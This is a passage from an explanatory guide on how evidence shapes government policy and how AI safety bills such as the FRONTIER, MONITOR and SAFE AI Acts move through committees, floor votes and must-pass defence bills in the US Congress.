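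The second experiment tested whether such information changes policy. The researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session on research about tax reminder letters. These letters are cheap, and several studies had found that they lead more people to pay. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came. The researchers asked officials in the municipalities 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending the letters.

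Among municipalities that received no invitation, 32 per cent were using the policy. Attending the session raised the probability of using it by 10 percentage points. Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on reform than those who stayed away, so the estimate comes from comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited, then adjusting for the share of invitees who attended. Since that share was 37.9 per cent, a 10-point effect among attendees implies a gap of about 4 points between the two full groups (10 × 0.379), which is the better guide to the effect of an invitation.

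This is strong evidence that a briefing can change what a government does, but weaker evidence that the research findings caused the change. Some mayors may have just learned that reminder letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation from the same trusted organisation might have worked as well. The session could also have drawn attention to unpaid tax in general, but then other remedies should have spread too, and the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying. Reminder letters are also much easier to adopt than most regulation, because a mayor can introduce them without a legislature and no industry stands to lose.

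### Why cities kept some measures and dropped others

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied what happens after a government tests a measure itself. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, ran 73 randomised trials with 30 American cities. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages and cleared the political obstacles beforehand. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department to find out whether it still used the version tested in the trial.

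Cities had adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Trials compared | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Measure appeared to do harm | 25% |
| Measure appeared to help, but the result could be chance | 25% |
| Measure helped, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City contact had left | 19% |
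| City contact still worked there | 33% |
| Message was new | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

Whether a message fit an existing routine predicted its adoption far better than the strength of the evidence did. The adoption rate was 55 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, while the researchers and practitioners whom the team had asked to forecast this gap expected 11 points. Printing and postage costs don't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so it can't be explained by better-run cities already sending more messages.

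DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference in adoption between existing and new letters mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sent a letter, someone had the job of sending it, and adopting the better version meant changing the words. Nobody had the job of sending a new letter again after its trial. The cities that dropped new messages stopped sending anything, rather than switching to other versions.

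Evidence may still matter, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Each third of the trials contains only about 24, so the gap between 17 and 38 per cent comes from roughly five trials. The researchers also did not assign existing and new messages at random, so an unmeasured difference could explain part of the 55-point gap, although the gap remained when they allowed for the differences they could measure.

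The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they looked at different stages of adoption. In Brazil, mayors learned from a briefing about a measure that most municipalities were not using. In the American trials, cities had already agreed to test the measure, and the study looked at whether they kept using it. Evidence may help more when a government is learning about a measure than when it is deciding whether to continue one it has tested. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some communication, though they note that another explanation would fit the data.

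When the team asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, priority from decision makers was a key factor, ahead of funding, training and logistical support. Stronger evidence was among the least helpful options. Adopting every effective message would have improved cities' target outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the messages they adopted improved them by only 0.89.

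The same mechanism is plausible in AI regulation, though letters and emails are very different from it. A state that already receives safety frameworks from frontier developers has staff who handle them, and it could more easily add a question to the form than set up a separate reporting system. The Illinois audit duty also builds on an existing document, because auditors check a framework that the developer already has to publish.

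### What congressional staff believe about voters

Officials also need evidence about what the public wants, and congressional aides often misjudge this. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). They asked each aide what share of constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions, and compared the answers with estimates of opinion in the same district or state.

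The aides' estimates were often far from the truth. For example, 92 per cent underestimated support for background checks. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more distorted views of their constituents, but this correlation doesn't show that the groups caused the errors. An office may consult business groups because it already believes that its voters share the groups' views.

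The 2016 survey did not cover AI, and its 101 aides were a small part of the staff of 535 members. Even so, the result gives supporters of a popular measure a reason to bring local polling to a meeting instead of assuming the office knows what voters think. The poll should cover the measure itself rather than a related subject such as data centres. Knowing that voters support a measure may still not persuade a member to back it, and the survey did not test this.

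### Choosing where to take a proposal

The evidence favours different approaches for different proposals.

| Approach | When it suits | What to bring | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | An agency is writing a rule, or officials are still learning the subject | A specific change, with reasons and data | Officials can acknowledge the comment and change nothing |
| Direct briefing | A decision maker could act but doesn't know the measure | A short account of the measure, its effect and local support for it | It depends on access, and interest may not last |
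| Work with the office that would carry it out | The measure can extend something the office already does | Draft wording, a procedure and an estimate of the work | The office may lack the power to act, or may weaken the measure to suit its routines |

Someone proposing incident reporting for AI developers should probably start with the office that would receive the reports. Its staff can say which existing form or process could include the new requirement. This makes a later briefing to a legislator or senior official more convincing, because the proposer can explain who would handle the reports. Writing a consultation submission then takes little extra work. In a rulemaking, a submission is worth filing even if officials seem unsympathetic, because the agency has to consider it and may later have to defend its decision in court.

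This order works less well for more ambitious proposals. An office asked to fit a measure into its existing routine may leave out whatever is new about it, such as independent access to the models. Most governments have no close equivalent to licensing of frontier models, so there may be no routine to fit it into. Its supporters need a senior official who will make it a priority and keep it one after the first announcement. They should also ask for deadlines in the text because, in Ball's experience, the parts of executive orders that agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines.

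## Getting a bill through committee

An agency can carry out some proposals under powers it already has, but a compulsory audit or a licensing system usually needs a new law, which in Congress means getting a bill through committee. Davis (2003), in *Legislative Procedures and the Legislative Agenda in the House of Representatives*, describes committees as the chamber's first screen, reviewing everything members introduce and choosing the bills they think deserve the whole House's time.

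### From referral to report

The process starts with *referral*. In the House, the Speaker sends each bill to the committee that covers its subject, on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. If a bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can name a primary committee and also send the bill to others, each of which considers only the part on its own subject. The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee.

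The committee's chair may then hold a *hearing*, where witnesses testify. The majority party picks most of them and the minority usually gets at least one, according to Jonathan Lewallen's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* (Niskanen Center, 2021). The committee next holds a drafting session, called a *markup*, where members propose amendments and vote on them. If the committee approves the result, it *reports* the bill to the full chamber, often with a written explanation.

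The chair doesn't have to start any of this. If the chair does nothing, whether to stop the bill or because they never read it, the bill expires when the Congress ends. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but most petitions fall short, partly because majority members who sign are defying their own leaders. Woodrow Wilson wrote that "a bill committed is a bill doomed" in 1885, long before he became president.

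Committees also do less legislative work than they once did. Lewallen found that hearings are much less likely to concern a particular bill than they were in the 1980s, and that committees advance a smaller share of the bills they receive. The number of hearings on general problems or on what agencies are doing has stayed about the same. Congress still passes roughly as many substantive laws as it did in 1981, apart from a dip between 2011 and 2016, so more of the work must be happening outside committees.

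He blames changes in the rules more than partisanship. In the 1970s the House began sending some bills to several committees at once. These committees competed to hold hearings, because the most active one could hope to lead the later negotiations. In the mid-1990s the new Republican majority let the Speaker name a primary committee for such a bill in advance. The other committees then had little to gain from working on the bill.

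The explanation is plausible, but the rule applies only to the House, which adopted it along with many other changes after the 1994 election. Lewallen also found that committees did less legislative work as federal spending grew, perhaps because they had more programmes to oversee. In any case, a bill's supporters should find out which committee is primary, since interest from any other committee helps much less.

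### What committees look for

Before any floor vote, committees select the few bills they will take up, a process called *winnowing*. Krutz (2005), in *Issues and Institutions*, assumes that members can't study thousands of bills, so they rely on cues such as who is sponsoring a bill. He tested this on every bill in five issue areas introduced in the House or the Senate between 1991 and 1998. Democrats controlled both chambers for the first half of that period and Republicans for the second, so the data include majorities of both parties.

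Several cues predicted which bills survived. In both chambers, the majority party influenced the selection and a senior sponsor improved a bill's chances, though both effects were stronger in the House. The sponsor's efforts also mattered. Presidential proposals were no more likely to survive than typical bills, which surprised Krutz.

The rules make that last result less strange. Davis points out that a president's proposal has no procedural priority and a member of Congress has to introduce it like any other. But he also expects Congress to seriously consider the proposals a president stresses most. An average over all presidential proposals could hide an advantage for those few.

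Volden and Wiseman study how a bill's sponsor affects its chances. Their Legislative Effectiveness Score credits members for each bill they introduce, and gives more credit if the bill receives committee action, gets beyond committee, passes the chamber or becomes law. A substantive bill counts five times as much as a commemorative one, and a major bill ten times as much. The average score in each chamber is 1. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), they found that chairs, majority-party members and long-serving members scored higher. Effective members also tended to concentrate on subjects they knew well and to look for allies outside their usual circle.

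Members' success rates can differ greatly. In the 118th Congress, the share of Gary Peters's bills that became law was about 12 times Marco Rubio's. This was partly because Peters's party held the majority and he chaired the Senate's government affairs committee. Lewallen found that the House and Senate government affairs committees have increased their legislative work since the 1980s, against the general trend. Peters may therefore have had an unusually productive committee as well as the power to set its timetable.

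Committee chairs also take cues from interest groups. Geoffrey Lorenz, in *Prioritized Interests* (2020), argues that chairs prefer to spend time on bills that could become law, and that support from groups with different interests is a sign that a bill could pass. Using groups' recorded positions on thousands of bills from 2005 to 2014, he found that bills with more varied supporters were more likely to receive committee consideration. The number of supporters and their campaign donations were poor predictors. On this evidence, support from an AI developer, a trade union and a consumer group would help a bill more than support from ten software companies.

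Lorenz's result is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since groups may endorse a bill because they hear that the committee plans to take it up. An uncontroversial bill will also both attract varied supporters and pass easily. Recruiting an unlikely ally therefore probably helps less than the comparison suggests, though it does remove an obstacle if the ally had a real objection and has dropped it.

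### Does the majority party block what divides it?

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party works like a cartel. Its members give party leaders and committee chairs the power to keep bills from a vote, and in return the leaders and chairs block bills that most of the party opposes. They block even bills that would pass, because a public split would damage the reputation that all the party's members run on.

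Cox and McCubbins's main evidence is the *roll rate*, the share of passed measures that most of a party voted against. In final votes on House bills, the majority party's rate is very low and the minority's is many times higher. Cox and McCubbins reason that the majority would be on the losing side more often if leaders did not block divisive bills.

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel objected that the parties' roll rates would differ even if parties had no power. The incoming House, where Democrats hold at least 259 seats and Republicans 173, is an example. A bill rolls the Democrats only if it passes with at least 130 of them voting no. That leaves at most 129 Democratic votes, so a bill that needs 218 would require 89 Republicans, more than half of them. Democrats can roll the Republicans without any Republican votes. A low roll rate for the majority is therefore consistent with the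 cartel theory but only weak evidence for it.

The theory also explains only some of the bills that die in committee. Most bills that committees neglect don't divide the majority party, because few of its members have heard of them. Krutz's results on seniority and effort suggest that even bills from sponsors in the same party fare differently. A claim that a bill was deliberately blocked is more convincing if most of the chamber would probably vote for it, most of the majority party opposes it, and the committee had time to take it up.

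### The Great American AI Act

The most ambitious bipartisan AI proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act. Two members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released it on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone files it as a bill. It ran to 269 pages, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft also covered notice of layoffs caused by AI and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

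For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

It was also so broad that, filed as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan instead put most of its contents into 11 bills and the rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party.

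Obernolte said in September that the 11 bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July. Fewer than 11 may have done so, because Saxena first gives that number in the article but then writes that each bill went to the committee responsible for its subject and that those assigned to Science had cleared it. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The FRONTIER Act went primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which is in charge of the safety rules, and additionally to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the referral. The Science Committee had cleared the research bills within weeks. By the definition used here, the research bills received serious consideration and the FRONTIER Act did not.

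Republican leaders' lack of enthusiasm and a shortage of time could both help explain the delay. In mid-September Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This gives some support to Cox and McCubbins, but it doesn't show that most House Republicans opposed this bill, which had a Republican lead sponsor. The House also had only one more week in session before the midterms. Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards, without success.

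The sponsors had meanwhile changed the text a good deal. The table compares three versions. The November column relies on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and on Politico's reporting, as summarised by Lau and colleagues.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Those adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Only those weaker than the federal rules |
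| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Broader reporting duties |
| AI that helps build new AI | No separate audit duty | No separate audit duty | New disclosure and audit duties |

The July version also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers and narrowed the definition of "catastrophic risk". In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the term covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The June draft had no single-incident requirement. Under the July version, a model that caused the same harm through many small failures might not qualify.

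The July changes won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the scope of preemption, now backs the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft but praised the new version in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lorenz's work suggests looking at who the supporters are as well as how many. Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits appealed to both large AI developers and safety advocates. But the tech trade group CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support.

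Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. But the midterms changed the terms of his partnership with Trahan, who on 19 November published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, and Broadband Breakfast's account of that date mentions no hearing. In early December she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not signed on to the new version.

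The July bill and any of the 11 that have not become law will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan will have to introduce her revision in the new Congress, where Democrats will chair the committees. Supporters can reuse the tested text, but they will have to go through committee referral again.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two more bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revision. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much control the government would have before a model is released.

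| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Control before release | A licence for each advanced model | Government safety standards, and power to block a release | No binding federal safety standards |

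Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters because the July break-ins happened during testing. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of their development. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

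The draft's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. Supporters would therefore be relying on the next administration to carry out most of the law, without yet knowing who will lead it.

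The strongest bill on paper is also not necessarily the most likely to get out of committee. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, which the other two currently lack, but its liability rules could send it to the House Judiciary Committee as well as Energy and Commerce. Trahan's bill requires less of companies and has already been through one round of objections. MONITOR has the clearest precedent, since Hashim and colleagues think it would write the Trump administration's current approach to new models into law. That could make it easier to defend to Republicans, though a president may prefer an informal power to one that Congress has defined.

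Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill also called the SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing. Someone counting support for "the SAFE AI Act" should check which bill a legislator means.

### The dispute over a select committee

Because AI falls under so many committees, some Democrats want a new one for it. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, proposing a select committee, meaning one set up for a particular subject. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, favours one with members from both chambers, mainly because of the danger of automated AI research.

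Van Hollen also wanted a joint committee and a stronger role for the existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He presented the joint committee as an addition that would not take over their legislative work (International Business Times UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*).

The people whose committees would be affected were cautious or hostile. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, as wanting to "see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Some incoming House chairs had lobbied against a select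 committee because they wanted to protect their jurisdiction. Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a select committee.

The chairs' objection may be sound, even though they have an obvious interest in keeping control. Existing committees have experienced staff and bills in progress, while a new one would spend its first months hiring. The new committee's value would depend mainly on whether it could report bills. If it could, supporters of a broad AI bill might need to persuade one chair instead of several. If it could only hold hearings and write reports, as Van Hollen's description implies, every bill would still have to go through the same committees as now.

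In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and Pelosi created the committee without the power to report bills. It held hearings for two years while climate legislation waited on Dingell's committee. Democrats then replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman, and in 2009 Energy and Commerce approved a major climate bill. The House passed it, but the Senate never voted on it. The hearings may have helped prepare members, but replacing an unsympathetic chair probably mattered more.

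Lewallen's research suggests another possible benefit of a new committee. Committees once legislated more because they were competing for control of a subject, and a rival with the power to report bills might restore some of that pressure. A committee limited to hearings would be a much weaker rival. Supporters of an AI safety bill have little reason to wait before approaching the existing chairs, because a sympathetic chair will be useful whether or not Schumer and the House leadership agree to a new committee.

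### Sponsor, committee and partner

The best sponsor is usually a member of the majority party who sits on the primary committee and will spend time on the bill. A chair is even better placed to get the bill a hearing, but chairs tend to have their own plans. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI framework in October that includes incident reporting, so someone proposing a reporting law might do better to offer her a well-drafted clause than to ask another senator to introduce a rival bill. When choosing among less powerful members, supporters can look at what happened to each member's earlier bills and whether the member pressed the committee to act on them.

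How a bill is drafted affects which committee receives it. A reporting system run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology would be more likely to go to the House Science Committee, while duties on companies backed by fines would probably go to Energy and Commerce. The Science Committee moved faster in 2026. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair it, names AI among her priorities, although she told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that politicisation might make AI bills harder than bills on quantum technology or fusion. But a bill written to stay within the Science Committee's subjects may have to leave out binding duties on companies.

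One reason to split a bill is that each part then needs fewer committees to release it. Suppose eight committees must each release their part of a bill, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The whole bill has only a 17 per cent chance of getting through (0.8 to the eighth power), while each part on its own would have an 80 per cent chance. The example exaggerates the danger, since a secondary committee often gives up its turn and the Speaker can set it a deadline. But it still shows why Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft.

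When a bill is divided, its popular parts can no longer help the difficult one pass. Members who wanted money for AI research could support the Science Committee's bills without accepting any safety rules. Obernolte sensibly planned to recombine the bills before a floor vote, but the FRONTIER Act had to get out of committee first. A safety measure with few natural supporters may do better if it is attached from the start to one or two popular provisions that belong to the same committee.

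Supporters face a similar trade-off when they look for a co-sponsor from the other party. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023) that members of Congress who attract more co-sponsors from the other party are more successful lawmakers. An early partner can also change the bill's text. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats supporting the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that he had backed the June draft to help develop a better bill.

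But the concessions an early partner gets depend on the balance of power at the time. Trahan accepted limits on state laws when Republicans controlled the House, and she removed most of those limits once her party had won it. In 2027 Democrats will still need some Republicans because of the Senate's rules and the president's veto, though they may be tempted to look for them later because they can report and pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. A Republican who joins before the markup can say which clauses would lose other Republicans while the committee can still change them easily. Supporters should therefore decide what they would refuse to trade for a Republican's signature, and then start looking for a partner before they introduce the bill.

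## Getting a vote and a signature

Once a committee has approved a bill, party leaders decide whether it gets time on the floor. It then needs enough votes to pass, usually more than a simple majority in the Senate, and the president's signature.

### Who controls the floor

In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee control the floor. The committee has nine members from the majority party and four from the minority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considering Legislation on the House Floor* (2025). For most major bills it writes a *special rule*, which sets the terms of debate and usually limits amendments to a fixed list or forbids them. The House approves the rule by a simple majority and then takes up the bill. A united majority can therefore pass a bill without any votes from the other party.

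Uncontroversial bills take a faster route called *suspension of the rules*. The Speaker chooses the bills, members debate each for up to 40 minutes without offering amendments, and two thirds of those voting must approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) counts 681 measures considered this way in the 118th Congress, out of 1,032 that reached the floor. Debate took about 12 minutes on average. Leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose, and only nine of the 545 House bills considered under suspension fell short of two thirds.

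A modest AI bill would probably take this route. Every Science Committee measure that reached the floor in that Congress took it, as did 87 per cent of the measures sponsored by the minority party. But the Senate passed only 172 (32 per cent) of the 545 House bills, so broad support in the House is often not enough to get a bill through the Senate.

The Senate's majority leader decides which bills to bring up, by custom rather than rule. Senators made 866 motions to take up a measure between 1979 and 2024, and all but 52 were made by the leader or apparently at the leader's direction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2024). The Senate adopted 18 of the 52, and only two of those led to a law.

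The Senate passes many bills by *unanimous consent*, without a vote. Party staff first ask every senator's office for objections, and a senator who objects can place a "hold" on the bill. The leader must then drop the bill or seek *cloture*, a vote to end debate that normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026) explains that opponents can force one cloture vote on taking up the bill and another on the bill itself, each followed by up to 30 hours of debate.

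One determined senator can therefore stop a minor bill that 60 others support, because the leader won't spend that much time on it. The bill's supporters should find out who has placed a hold and what would lift it. Rewriting the bill won't help if the senator is holding it to gain leverage over another bill.

### The votes in January 2027

Democrats have won 260 House seats, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Winning both would give Republicans 175 House seats, and they will have 44 in the Senate. The table assumes that everyone votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

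| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House under a special rule | 218 | 260 | None |
| Pass the House by the fast procedure | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 (17%) |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 (17%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

Finding four Republican senators to help end debate on a Democratic priority may be harder than it sounds. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that three might agree, but that whoever supplied the 60th vote would face a well-funded primary challenge. It adds that Democrats might need a fifth Republican if Democratic senator John Fetterman didn't vote with his party.

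The article is about party priorities such as health subsidies, which divide the parties more than AI does. Wiblin thinks some AI measures could win the votes of 70 to 90 senators. His examples include making companies protect their models from theft. He is less sure about incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and he gives no vote count for any of these measures. If he is right, the popular measures would avoid the problem of the 60th vote, because no single Republican's vote would be decisive.

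Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they are divided over it. Chuck Schumer has refused to commit either way, according to *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). Abolition would do little for strong AI rules while Donald Trump is president. It would help only bills he is willing to sign, because overriding a veto would still take 67 senators.

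Congress rarely overrides a veto. It has overridden 112 of 2,599 since 1789, or about 4 per cent, according to India TV's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026). The rate is closer to 7 per cent without pocket vetoes. A pocket veto kills a bill because Congress has adjourned, and Congress can't override it.

Support for a bill can also collapse after a veto. Trump vetoed two infrastructure bills that had passed Congress unanimously, and in January 2026 the House failed to override either veto, as KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes* reports. On one of them, a Colorado water project, 35 Republicans, about 16 per cent of those in the House at the time, joined all 213 Democrats, according to The Conclave. If the same share of the new House's 175 Republicans voted to override, that would be 28 votes, leaving the House two short. A water project is a poor guide to votes on AI,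 but these vetoes show that unanimous passage doesn't guarantee the two-thirds vote needed for an override.

Trump may be open to bargaining. He has welcomed the label "Mr Veto" and expects repeated vetoes to push Democrats into negotiating, according to Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy* (2026). On 3 December he also signed a major bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate had passed it 63–32, with 14 Democrats in favour (Greenberg Traurig, *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The law requires new data centres to plan to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. He will therefore accept some duties on the AI industry, at least in a bill he wants for other reasons.

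### Must-pass bills

A *must-pass bill* is one that legislators feel bound to pass, such as the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A measure attached to such a bill doesn't need its own floor time or 60 votes. It also has some protection from a veto, because a president can't strike out single provisions.

Leaders accept additions to a package partly to win votes, because a senator whose proposal is included has a reason to support the whole package. Leaders also save floor time by passing many small measures at once. They tend to refuse an addition that would lose more votes than it gains.

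An addition has to satisfy several people. The House and Senate negotiators who write the final text can leave it out, and party leaders and the chair of the committee that covers its subject can object. The White House and companies lobby all of them. Once the negotiators have finished, members generally have to accept or reject the whole package.

Even a must-pass bill can stall or be vetoed. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's defence bill, citing the conflict with Iran and the bill's cost. The vote to begin debate was 50–46, ten short of the 60 needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The defence bill sets policy and authorises spending, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. Wiblin therefore overstates the risk of vetoing it when arguing that a president can hardly veto must-pass bills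 because doing so would mean a government shutdown or no defence budget.

Trump vetoed the defence bill in 2020, partly because it didn't repeal online platforms' protection from lawsuits. It is the only one of his 12 vetoes that Congress has overridden. Members who might not have defied him over any single provision voted to override him to pass the whole package.

The main drawback of putting a measure in a package of hundreds of provisions is that it gets less scrutiny. It may get no debate or recorded vote of its own, so voters can't tell which members supported it. Negotiators can also change the wording shortly before the vote, when outsiders have little chance to find mistakes. This may hurt the law's supporters later, because if a clause is unclear, judges will have fewer committee reports and speeches to help them interpret it.

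### Chip export controls in the defence bill

Congress's attempts to restrict sales of AI chips to China show how much depends on the final negotiations. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to defense legislation. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers first. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that the negotiators left it out. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with White House support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

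Banks and others tried again in 2026 with three bills. The table follows Eastland's account of the versions under negotiation in early December.

| Bill | Main effect | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Also aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using such chips remotely in overseas data centres |
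| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia and others had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
| Match Act | Further restricts sales of chipmaking equipment | Firms such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools; an earlier version banned servicing |

The House passed its defence bill in July without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so supporters had to get the measures into the final package. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December. The negotiators had not yet published the text. The measures are likely to become law, but both chambers must still pass the package and Trump must sign it.

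Since 2025, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had damaged the company's standing in Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries now both supported adding chip restrictions. Trump had also said repeatedly that China shouldn't be able to buy Blackwell chips, so the main ban matched his stated position. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because they came together within a few weeks. But the bills were ready, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42–2 in January, long before the scandal broke.

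The case also shows the loss of scrutiny. In November, Lau and colleagues described the updated AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban, but Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months. Until the negotiators publish the text, outsiders can't tell whether the ban has become weaker or one description is incomplete.

Defence bills suit measures with a clear link to national security. The House version would also create a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only for systems that the Defense Department develops, buys or uses. Extending it to private developers would bring in other committees, and any of their chairs could object. Even with its narrow scope, the programme could give a wider law an existing reporting process to build on.

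### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act had in its favour

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 became law as a standalone bill. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February. The House passed it 409–2 in April, using the fast procedure, and Trump signed it in May.

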